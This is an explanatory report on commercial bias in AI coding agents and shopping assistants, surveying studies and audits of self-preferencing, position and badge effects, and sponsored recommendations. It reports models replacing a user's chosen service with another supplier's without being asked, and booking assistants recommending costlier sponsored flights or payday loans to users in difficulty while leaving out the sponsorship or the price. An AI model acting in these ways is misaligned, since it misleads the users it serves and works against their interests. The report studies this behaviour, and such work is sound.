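The models might still have planned the whole project in advance. When the researchers revealed the tasks one at a time, with the same plain instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash's carry-over fell from 95% to 76%, while Nova Pro's stayed at about 66%. Planning therefore explains some of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and apparently none of it in Nova Pro.

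These results all come from newly created projects, and Catal and colleagues did not measure how difficult or expensive it would be for a user to change supplier later. But earlier tests showed that coding agents generally follow existing code, so a choice made in the first minutes of a project could influence agents that work on it much later.

### Preferences among cloud companies and unrequested replacements

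An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), lacks VIBench's controls but examines what models do to a supplier the user has already chosen, which VIBench does not. It tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of software, from speech recognition to sending email. Two of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo), and one each came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

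When the models wrote code from scratch, their choices were concentrated on a few suppliers. Zhang and colleagues measured a median Gini index of 0.80, where 0 means all suppliers get equal use and values near 1 mean one supplier gets almost all of it. In speech recognition, 79% of the programs used Google. The prompt asked for "open-source services" even though many of the options were paid cloud services, and this wording may have affected what the models chose.

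Concentration of this kind is poor evidence of a commercial tie. In the VIBench data, the concentration of a model's choices had almost no correlation with how much it favoured its own developer. *The Invisible Hand* provides a more useful comparison between models, covering 15 kinds of software that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer. Most models preferred Amazon most often. Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of the 15, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because Llama, made by Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon.

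Microsoft did poorly with every model, including OpenAI's. In code for cloud hosting, the seven models used Amazon in over 30% of cases and Microsoft's Azure in 2%, although a market report cited by Zhang and colleagues gave the two companies 32% and 23% of the cloud market. Neither popularity nor partnerships easily explains this result. However, market share is only a rough guide to what appears in training data, since large companies may use Azure heavily in code that they keep private.

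The rest of the prompts contained working or faulty code that already used a particular service. The models had to debug it, translate it from Python to Java, add tests or a new function, or remove dead code. In 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%, the model replaced the service with another supplier's without being asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%.

The study grew out of a case in which one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same request, fixed the error and kept Dragonfly.

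The case is not typical. Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 15% of replacements across the seven models, and the rest went to a wide range of suppliers. The models replaced Microsoft's services more often than any other company's. Translating code between programming languages was among the tasks with the most replacements, some of which may be unavoidable because a Python library often has no Java version. When the models only had to add tests or a function, the replacement rate was 0.3%.

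Even a low rate of replacement can matter if users don't notice it. In a small user study that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the tests, 87% of participants did not directly spot the replacement and accepted the code. The tests used single responses from old models. A current agent that runs a project's tests and shows its changes line by line might make fewer replacements, or at least make them easier to see.

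### A model's preference for its own name

Some of the bias could come from what a model has been told about itself. A chatbot's system prompt usually names the model and its developer. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested the effect of this information in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*.

One study used a word-association task adapted from psychology. The model gets two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "terrible", and writes one of the names after each word. An answer is self-favouring if the model puts its own name after a good word or the rival's name after a bad one. A model with no preference would give self-favouring answers for about 50% of the words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them for 87% to 98%.

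When the researchers reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface instead, the preference vanished, with 51% of answers favouring GPT over Claude and 53% favouring GPT over Gemini. The interface adds no line about the model's identity, and without one GPT-4o sometimes answered that it was Claude. When the researchers added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of answers, compared with 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

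The models also favoured their own developers over rival companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of answers under its true identity and 10% under a false one. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less, favouring Google over OpenAI in 85% of answers under its true identity and 44% when the prompt named it as ChatGPT. The effect even appeared for Kingo, an invented model with an invented developer. Familiarity cannot explain that result, because no training data about Kingo existed.

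Word associations do not necessarily predict purchasing decisions. Lehr and colleagues note that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates. They therefore also asked models to rate job candidates who had praised a particular model, security software powered by a particular model, and a medical chatbot. Under its true identity, GPT-4o rated GPT-powered security software 5.74 out of 7 and the same software powered by Gemini 5.62. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, it rated them 5.60 and 5.88 respectively.

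These differences are small, often less than a quarter of a point, and not all went the expected way. Gemini under its true identity rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-powered one. Still, a small difference in ratings may determine which option an agent picks when it can pick only one. An instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the ratings.

There is separate evidence that models are biased towards their own work when they grade it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

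A model may rate its own output highly simply because it tends to agree with itself. According to *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a model that grades its own answer is in effect answering the same question twice. This tendency would not make Gemini prefer Google's cloud, but it could make an agent too ready to write a component itself when a supplier's product would serve the user better.

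### By-product or intent

Catal and colleagues measured what the models' code used. They warn that the results don't prove deliberate favouritism or any particular mechanism inside the model. At least four causes could produce the same figures.

The simplest explanation for a model favouring its developer's products is documentation. Google has good reason to train its models on good code examples for its own services, and may have more of them than its rivals do. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation for Gemini's preferences, and the extra-training experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues shows that the mechanism can work. But models from one company presumably learn from much the same documents, so documentation alone does not easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google in single answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, or why Amazon's two models differed by 26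 points.

Later training could explain such differences if the practice tasks for some models happen to use the developer's own cloud. This might also help explain why the bias grows in agentic work, if developers train models for it on projects their own engineers set up. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the tasks.

A third possible explanation is the system prompt line that names the model's developer. If so, a coding agent's choices should change when the line names a different developer, as the ratings did.

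Another possible explanation is deliberate tuning, in which a company trains or instructs its model to favour its own products. A uniform company policy seems unlikely given the scattered results in VIBench, where Amazon's Nova-2 Lite picks Google nearly four times as often as Amazon. A company could still have tuned a single model, or only its agents.

Several tests could help separate these causes:

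- **Comparing a model before and after later training.** If the bias is already there beforehand, the general training data is the likely source. Outsiders can do this only where a developer publishes both versions.
- **Checking whether the code works.** VIBench records which supplier the code uses but not whether the code runs correctly. If Gemini wrote better code for Google Cloud than for Amazon's, by a wider margin than the controls did, its preference would partly reflect skill.
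- **Changing the names.** A tester could give Google's documentation to the models under an invented company name. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) used this design for consumer products and found that the same page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. For suppliers, the question would be whether Gemini lost more of its preference than the controls did.
- **Changing the identity.** Telling Gemini that it is Amazon's Nova, and then running the same coding tasks, would show how much the identity line matters.
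- **Following a model through an acquisition.** When a model developer buys a toolmaker, as OpenAI did with Statsig and Anthropic with Bun, a tester can compare models from before and after the purchase. A jump that appears only in the buyer's models would point to the tie, though it could still come from new documentation.

None of these would show whether a bias was intended, because a developer could deliberately produce one through any of the same channels. Only internal evidence could show intent, such as the instructions given to the people who rate answers, the rules for choosing training data, or messages about why a company made a change. Unlike a researcher, a competition authority can demand such records.

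Now that a public benchmark exists, a developer can measure its own models' bias and decide whether to correct it. A company that finds a 39-point bias towards its own cloud and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it, even if it did not create it deliberately. How much the difference between creating a bias and keeping one matters in law depends on the tests for self-preferencing, but a rival supplier loses the customer in either case.

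## Controlled tests of shopping agents

In the coding tests, a supplier's place in a list mattered about as much as its tie to the model's developer. Shopping agents routinely work from lists arranged by a shop, which decides the order of products and which ones carry labels such as "Sponsored". Researchers test how much this arrangement influences an agent by building mock shops in which they can change one feature at a time.

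### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), a team from Columbia, Yale and the AI company MyCustomAI, built one such shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The shop shows an agent eight products of one kind, such as toothpastes or fitness watches, in a fixed grid, and the agent puts one in the basket. The researchers varied the products' prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also shuffled the products' positions and attached badges at random, so differences in product quality cannot explain the effects of position or badges. The badges were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) and a scarcity tag suggesting that stock was low.

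The detailed results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,700 and 4,000 choices each. The researchers fitted a standard statistical model in which every product has a score. The score adds up the effects of position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself, and a higher score makes a choice more likely. If a change adds β to the score of a product that the agent used to pick at rate p, the new rate is:

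*new rate = p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)*

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a β of 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a product being picked by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A product that Claude picked 10% of the time without the badge would be picked 24.3% of the time with it (0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289)). The table gives the new rate after three changes to a product that starts at 10%.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
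|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini were all slightly less likely to pick an advertised product and much more likely to pick one the shop had endorsed. A scarcity tag had little effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 but made Gemini somewhat less likely to pick the product. Relying on an endorsement is reasonable if the shop awards it on merit, but the agent cannot check this, and a shop could endorse its own brands.

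The models also picked products in the top row more often. According to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 was biased towards the left of the row, Claude towards the centre and Gemini towards the right. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and was about five times as likely to pick it in the middle of the top row. The top left corner gave only half that increase. The most valuable position a shop can sell therefore depends on which agent is shopping.

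Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much a seller could raise its price after each improvement without losing sales. Moving from the second row to the first let a seller roughly double its price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but raise it by only 17% with Gemini. The "Overall Pick" badge allowed an increase of 92% with Claude, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini. Doubling the number of reviews allowed an increase of between 17% and 37%.

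An advertiser in a real shop usually gets a better position along with the "Sponsored" label. If a product chosen 10% of the time in the second row moves to the first row and gains the label, the published estimates imply a new rate of about 23% with Claude and 21% with GPT-4.1, but only about 11% with Gemini. The label's small penalty therefore doesn't prevent paid placement from influencing Claude and GPT-4.1.

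The position effect persisted without the page's visual design. Given a plain text list of the same data, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position effect remained.

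A preference for products at the top of the page can be reasonable. Real shops tend to put relevant and well-selling products first, so position carries some information about quality. The experiment removed that information by shuffling the products, and the agents could not detect this. The same preference would harm the buyer in a shop that sells its top positions to the highest bidder.

In some simpler tests, one product was clearly the best, such as the cheapest of several otherwise equal products. Some models missed small differences in price or rating, or dismissed them as display errors. Newer models do better on these tests. In a later poster on the same project, Besbes and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested. They still report biases when no product is clearly best: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored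 products and a large benefit from the shop's endorsement.

### Favourites, updates and rewritten descriptions

Each agent tended to buy a few of the eight products repeatedly and ignore others entirely. Part of this follows from the test's design. Human buyers spread their purchases partly because they want different things, but the agent knew nothing about the shopper, so it had no reason to buy different toothpastes for different people.

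The agents also disagreed with one another more than the models in *BiasBusters* did when choosing between online services. Claude favoured one brand of fitness watch nearly twice as often as the other two models did. If shoppers use several different agents, the market might therefore be less concentrated than any one agent's choices suggest.

When the researchers replaced an older version of Gemini with a newer one, market shares shifted in several product categories even though the listings stayed the same. Claude Code's switch from Prisma to Drizzle was a similar shift in coding. A shop that changes its ranking can also disrupt sellers' business, but it knows that it has made the change, whereas a model developer may release an update without measuring its effect on product sales.

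Sellers can respond by rewriting their listings for agents. To test this, Allouah and colleagues first had a buying agent choose 200 times among eight products, and randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. They then gave a second model the page, the product's features and every product's share of sales, and asked it to improve the description without inventing features or stuffing it with irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 choices with the products in the same positions.

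The average gain from a rewrite was 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying agent, the change was not statistically significant. The rest included gains of 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini.

Some of these rewrites may help the buyer, since describing a product's real features more clearly helps an agent match it to a request. But a gain of 20 points from new wording, with the product and price unchanged, means either the old description or the new one misled the agent about how the product compared with its rivals. The rewriting was also mild compared with deliberate attacks, in which a seller hides instructions to the agent in a page.

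### Agents compared with people

Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so their experiment cannot show whether agents are easier to influence than people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues included a human comparison in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). Their tool, ABxLab, sits between a website and an agent and changes the page before the agent reads it. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

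In each main trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to decide which product was better and add it to the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products from a test shop. In two thirds of the set-ups, they added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "This product is a limited edition". They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with equal ratings and equal prices. Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices between the original pairs.

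Among the people, seeing a product first changed its chance of being chosen by 4 percentage points. A higher rating raised it by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and an added line of text by 9.9. For the agents, some of these effects exceeded 90 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten or more times as susceptible to these influences as people are.

That comparison mixes susceptibility with consistency. If two products are identical except that one costs a dollar less, a shopper who always picks the cheaper one shows a price effect of 100 points and one who tosses a coin shows none, yet the first is the better shopper. The researchers set most models to answer with little randomness, so a model that leans slightly towards one product will pick it nearly every time. The 30 people had different tastes and weren't spending their own money, which may be why price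 affected their choices so little, even though one product in a pair could cost up to 50% more than the other.

Some of the added lines should also affect an agent's choice. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, and a shopper should care that a product cannot be returned. It is more troubling when an agent follows a claim that gives it no useful information. When two products have the same rating and price, an agent can use even a weak claim such as "best seller" as a tiebreaker with little harm to the user. The harm would be greater in a real shop if the agent relied on the claim instead of comparing the products.

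In another test, Cherep and colleagues described the user to the agent, for example as someone on a tight budget. The agents treated such preferences almost as fixed rules. This suggests that users can override much of what a seller writes on the page by stating what matters to them, although they lose out if the agent rigidly rejects a much better product that is only slightly more expensive.

### Why the results on position differ

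A more recent study, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), found instead that agents searched more extensively than people did, and that a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected less for agents than for people. The study compared field data on human shoppers with 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

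The disagreement comes partly from the difference between the two human baselines. Shoppers facing a long list save time by stopping early, so the listings further down lose most of their visitors. An agent can read the whole list with little effort. ABxLab showed people only two products, both already open, so ignoring the second saved them no effort and the order could hardly affect them.

The studies also measured different decisions. Wadi and Ma separated the listings an agent inspected from the one it finally chose. Allouah and colleagues showed all eight products at once, so their experiment is closer to a test of the final choice. For that choice, Wadi and Ma found position effects mainly when models used less reasoning effort. Two of the models Allouah and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are faster, cheaper models, which may have made the position effects in their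 experiment larger.

But reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. Agents in ABxLab wrote out their thoughts before each action and still showed order effects. These effects also persisted in the newer models on the poster by Besbes and colleagues.

Layout also affects which products agents look at and favour. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, much as language models overlook material in the middle of a long text. Higher reasoning effort reduced this effect in every model that showed it. The problem is less likely to arise in a grid of eight products. Preferred positions can also differ by format within the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the centre of the top row on a web page but the first entry in a text list.

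A position effect from one layout therefore does not carry over to another, which affects research that builds on these numbers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a simulation that assumes position affects an agent's choice roughly eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price do. That may be fair for some models on a fixed page, but Wadi and Ma's results suggest the ratio is too high for agents that search widely and reason at length. Such agents cost more to run, so users of free services may be more exposed to position effects than paying customers.

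### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

In all of these experiments, the agent had no stated reason to serve anyone but the shopper. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested agents that had such a reason. The researchers had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The system prompt included a suggestion to favor certain airlines, whose ticket sales earned the company a commission. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a cheaper one, with the sponsored flight costing almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a preference for particular airlines would not distort the results.

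Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Results were similar with two other wordings of the company's request.

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight in 64% of trials with users who seemed well off and 49% with users who seemed poor. The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but all of them show a very large gap between the two groups. Reasoning widened the gap. It raised the rate for well-off users by about 17 percentage points. The rate for poorer users fell by nine points on average, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. So although extra reasoning helped against position effects in Wadi and Ma's sessions, it did not reliably help against a sponsor's influence here.

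In a follow-up, the researchers stated the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and a commission rate of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted each model's choices to a formula:

*log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored price)*

Here α is the model's basic leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models had a strong basic leaning and took some account of the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. They seem mostly to have followed the request itself rather than calculated what the company would earn. Wu, Liu and colleagues caution that models which already recommend the sponsor nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises.

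When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored one in 21% of cases on average. Most of the exceptionally high rates came from weaker models.

In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive sponsored flight, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored option. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the responses for these measures, which adds some uncertainty.

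The worst result concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The researchers told ten models to promote such lenders to a user in financial trouble when it was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of them recommended a lender in more than 60% of trials, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did.

The wide spread of results shows that the models had some discretion, even though developers train them to follow system prompts and the difference between a suggestion and an order is small. One could argue that the models were only doing what the company asked, as a human sales assistant would, but a user who asks for a recommendation may not know that the assistant is working for somebody else.

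When told to put the customer first, many models recommended the sponsor less often, though often still more than the instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and often did so over 90% of the time even when told to consider only the user's interests. The paper does not establish why.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiments on twelve models. Its estimate of GPT-3.5's basic leaning came within four percentage points of the original. When the user briefly asked for a comparison, every model stopped preferring sponsored products, except for the harmful products. This fits the rest of the evidence, since an assistant can hardly justify the more expensive flight when a table shows both prices side by side. The repeat also had three hidden errors in its implementation, which the original paper's description was not precise enough to prevent, so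 exact rates in studies of this kind deserve some caution.

### A label on a page and an instruction from the operator

Agents avoided sponsored products in the Columbia and Yale shop but promoted them in the flight experiment. The two results are compatible because "sponsored" meant different things. In the shop, the label meant that somebody had paid to show the product, and the agent, buying for the shopper, treated that as a slight reason for doubt. In the flight experiment, the company that ran the assistant used the system prompt to ask it to favour the sponsor. Models learn to treat system prompts as coming from someone with authority over their work.

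An agent can therefore be sceptical of other companies' advertisements and still promote those of its own operator. For example, a travel company's assistant searching an outside website might rank a hotel lower for carrying the site's "Sponsored" label, then recommend a more expensive hotel that pays the travel company a commission. The label test would detect only the bias against the sponsored hotel.

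A direct test would keep the products the same and change only whom the agent works for. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), another study by Wadi and Ma varies whom a shopping agent acts for. The related theory of commissions and delegated shopping concerns when an adviser paid by sellers will still give good advice.

If ChatGPT's advertisements do not affect its answers, as OpenAI says, the flight experiment is more relevant to the assistants of shops and travel companies than to ChatGPT, because the business that writes those assistants' instructions also profits from the sale. The experiment also used only prompts to create the preference. A company could instead train the same preference into a model, and a user or tester would not find it by reading the system prompt.

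### What a mock shop leaves out

Nobody in these shops paid for a product or had to use it. The experiments measure which product the agent picked, and researchers can call a pick bad only where one option is better by some agreed standard, as with a cheaper but otherwise equal flight. Most purchases have no such standard. A set of experiments with people, by Salvi and colleagues, comes closer to measuring a real outcome. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that, across two experiments with 2,012 participants, a chatbot that actively promoted randomly sponsored e-books got far more people to choose them than ordinary placement in search results did. When participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it, though this is a rather coarse test of how much they valued their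 choice.

Returns would also limit what sellers gain from rewriting product descriptions. If a new description wins sales for a disappointing mousepad, some buyers will send it back and leave poor reviews. Because agents respond strongly to ratings, the seller could lose more than the new description gained. The tests in mock shops end when the agent adds a product to the basket, so they measure the gain but not this later loss.

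The experiments also give the agent no previous orders to guide it, so they could overstate or understate the biases in repeat purchases. If a household reorders the same toothpaste every month, position and badges no longer affect the choice. But if position decided which toothpaste the agent bought first, that effect would last through years of reorders, much as an early choice of cloud service spread through the later files of a coding project.

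Finally, sellers would adapt. In the rewriting test, only one of the eight sellers changed its listing, and it gained share at the expense of the other seven. If all eight had the same kind of help, their gains would average zero, because the shares always add up to 100%. Sellers could also change their prices. If an "Overall Pick" badge let a seller charge 92% more and still sell as much to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, the seller would have good reason to raise its price. The buyer would then pay more because of the agent's bias, even if the agent chose the right product.

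## Audits of coding and shopping agents on sale

Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT combine a model with a harness, a search tool and connectors to outside services, all of which the seller can change without notice. An audit tests the finished product from the outside by sending it requests and recording what it picks. The results are closer to what customers get than results from a bare model or a mock shop. But the cause of a preference is harder to isolate, because it could come from any part of the product, and an outsider can seldom switch one part off to see whether the preference disappears.

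The tester's own computer can also affect the results. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) ran 23 models in five harnesses on three small programming tasks. He gave every run a clean home directory, because otherwise Claude Code loaded his Gmail and calendar connectors and Google's Antigravity loaded other tools he had set up. Each family of models had recognisable habits, but he ran each model in only one harness, so some of those habits may come from the harness.

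A product can change overnight. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports figures from a company that tracks ChatGPT's web searches. On 8 August 2026, the share of searches that used an operator to limit results to one website jumped from under 0.5% to about 16%. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced only that it was making a model more reliable with facts. An audit from July could therefore be out of date by August.

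### Strong defaults in Claude Code

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) describes Amplifying's first audit, which used four small new projects, such as a web application and a command-line tool. The researchers sent Claude Code 100 requests covering 20 categories of software, ran them three times with each of three Claude models, and reset the project after every request. No request named a product, and a typical one was "i need a database, what should i use". Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main pick.

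Claude Code picked GitHub Actions to test and publish code automatically in 152 of 162 cases (94%). It picked Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 cases (91%). In the other six, it wrote mock payment screens instead of picking another payment company.

These percentages rest on less evidence than the counts suggest. The Stripe figure comes from five wordings of a request in two projects, run three times on each of three closely related models. The published margin of error, 83% to 96%, wrongly treats all 70 answers as independent.

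In 252 picks, or 12% of the total, Claude Code wrote the code itself instead of choosing an existing tool. These picks were spread across 12 of the 20 categories. By the study's own figures, custom code was the top pick in only three: feature flags (switches that turn a function on for some users only), login systems and real-time updates. Ong's later article describes it as the top pick in all 12. In the Python project, Claude Code built the login system from scratch every time, so a company that sells login services may lose more customers to the agent itself than to any rival.

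The test may exaggerate Claude Code's habit of building tools itself. Nobody answered its questions, and Armature found that agents build more themselves when they cannot ask permission to bring in an outside company. Of the 357 responses without a clear pick, 57% had none because Claude Code had stopped to ask a question or request permission. Separate copies of Claude Code read the responses and extracted the picks. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the cases counted as home-made by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine.

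Claude Code often mentioned some well-known products but rarely or never picked them. It mentioned Redux, a long-established library for managing the data inside a web page, 23 times but never picked it. Claude Code also never picked MongoDB, a popular database, but offered it as an alternative 17 times and mentioned it another 30 times. SendGrid, an email service, was an alternative 55 times and the main pick seven times.

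Claude Code evidently had information about these products, so its picks don't depend only on how well known a product is. But being listed as an alternative does little for a supplier if the user accepts the first suggestion. A user who reads the whole answer might still choose SendGrid, but the study could not measure how often that happens.

### How far the agents agree

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same 60 requests to Codex, running GPT-5.3, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, in five projects. The two agents had the same top choice in seven of 12 categories. In six of those, it was custom code rather than an existing product, and in the seventh it was Grafana, for collecting logs.

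Armature's larger audit, from September 2026, added Cursor. Armature collected statistics on thousands of public projects and had coding agents build 75 codebases to match those statistics, with invented company names and histories. It then removed services from copies of the codebases and asked the agents being audited to supply what was missing. The codebases are more varied than Amplifying's. However, because coding agents wrote them, they may be more familiar to other agents than a real company's code.

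Armature divided its results into cells, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool in only 42% of them. This doesn't necessarily mean less agreement than Ong found, since three agents are less likely to all agree than two. For building voice agents, which hold spoken conversations, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi.

Armature links the disagreements to where the agents get their information, since Codex searches the web far more often than Claude Code. This is plausible, but the agents also use different models and instructions. Running each agent with its search tool on and then off would be a better test. Language may also matter. According to a summary by Amplifying, Claude and two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, made different choices when asked the same questions in English and in Chinese.

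Identifying which product an agent picked can be difficult. In the Codex comparison, Ong first used a pattern-matching program, then reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand and corrected the main pick in 224 of them, or 15%. Armature used a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to identify picks from the conversation and code changes, and to classify sessions as valid or invalid. It ran 16,893 sessions and published 5,292, less than a third. Some filtering was necessary, for example where the existing code had already settled the choice, but the published shares depend on which sessions Gemini kept. Armature has published the full records of these sessions, so others can check them.

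### Picks that match ownership

Ong included two categories in the Codex comparison because a model developer had bought a company in each. OpenAI owns Statsig, which sells feature flags and tools for testing new features on some users. Anthropic owns Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs packages for them. Each agent picked its own developer's product far more often than the other agent did.

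The table shows these gaps, others from the same comparison, and figures for two Python tools from a separate Amplifying study. Percentages are shares of each agent's main picks in the relevant test.

| Product | Owner | Claude Code | Codex | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | 63% | 13% | 50 |
| Cloudflare Workers | Cloudflare | 9% | 49% | 40 |
| Twilio | Twilio | 59% | 25% | 34 |
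| Statsig | OpenAI | 0% | 27% | 27 |
| Cloudflare Images | Cloudflare | 0% | 22% | 22 |
| Ruff | Astral, which OpenAI agreed to buy | 49% | 45% | 4 |
| uv | Astral, which OpenAI agreed to buy | 28% | 28% | under 1 |

Gaps of 30 or 40 points also occur for products that neither developer owns. Statsig's gap is therefore not unusually large for these two agents, and ownership is only one possible explanation for it.

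Both agents mentioned both products, which is Ong's best argument that their picks reflect more than ignorance of the rival's product. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 of 75 responses and never made it the main pick, while Codex mentioned it in 31 and picked it in 20. Claude Code mentioned Bun in 29 responses and picked it in 19, while Codex mentioned it in 22 and picked it in four. Claude Code lists more alternatives per answer, so each mention means less, which may explain part of the difference for Statsig.

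Comparing only two agents cannot show which one is biased. Codex might favour Statsig, or Claude Code might avoid a competitor's product. VIBench addressed this problem by adding control models, and a coding agent with no tie to either company could serve as a control here.

The Bun result comes from only 30 responses per agent, to five requests in two projects, and it also depends on how one labels an answer. One request asked for something faster than the current setup. Codex replied that the user should stay with Node.js, the standard choice, and perhaps use Bun to speed up installation. Claude Code recommended Bun for its speed, then added that the project's server would still run on Node.js. Codex's answer counts as a pick for Node.js and Claude Code's as a pick for Bun, although the practical advice is similar.

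In a published Statsig example, Codex recommended Statsig and linked to its documentation and price list, while Claude Code ranked it fourth, behind PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Vercel's own service. Codex gave Statsig's free allowance as 2 million events, and Claude Code gave it as 500 million a month. At least one of these figures is almost certainly wrong, and a pricing error could easily change which supplier looks best for a small company.

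Codex's choice of the Realtime API for voice agents is another match, since OpenAI makes both. The companies behind Claude Code and Cursor had no equivalent product. The three picks also do somewhat different jobs: Twilio connects telephone calls, the Realtime API supplies a model that listens and speaks, and Vapi combines such parts into a service. Codex may have treated the task mainly as a search for a speech model. Armature's result doesn't distinguish this explanation from a preference for OpenAI.

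### Were the preferences there before the deals?

If a model preferred a product before the model's developer bought the company behind it, the purchase cannot have caused the preference. But a preference that appears after the purchase isn't proof that the purchase caused it, since it might also come from newer training data.

The clearest result concerns Astral. OpenAI announced on 19 March 2026 that it would buy the company, and Astral's team has since joined OpenAI, according to the programming podcast Talk Python. *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Codex and Claude Code that month on 35 requests about Python tools. It used the same versions of the agents as the earlier comparison, so OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3 before announcing the deal.

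Ruff, which checks and formats code, and uv, which installs packages, together took 75% of the picks. Claude Code, a rival's agent, chose Ruff slightly more often than Codex did, so OpenAI's purchase of Astral cannot explain Codex's preference. Astral's tools were already being downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Astral*. Some of the requests were also for the "best" or "fastest" option, wording that suits tools known for speed.

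In one published example, both agents recommended Pyright over ty, Astral's newer tool for checking data types. Codex noted that ty was still in beta. These results provide a baseline. If later versions of Codex recommend ty or uv more often and Claude Code does not, the purchase becomes a more likely cause of the change.

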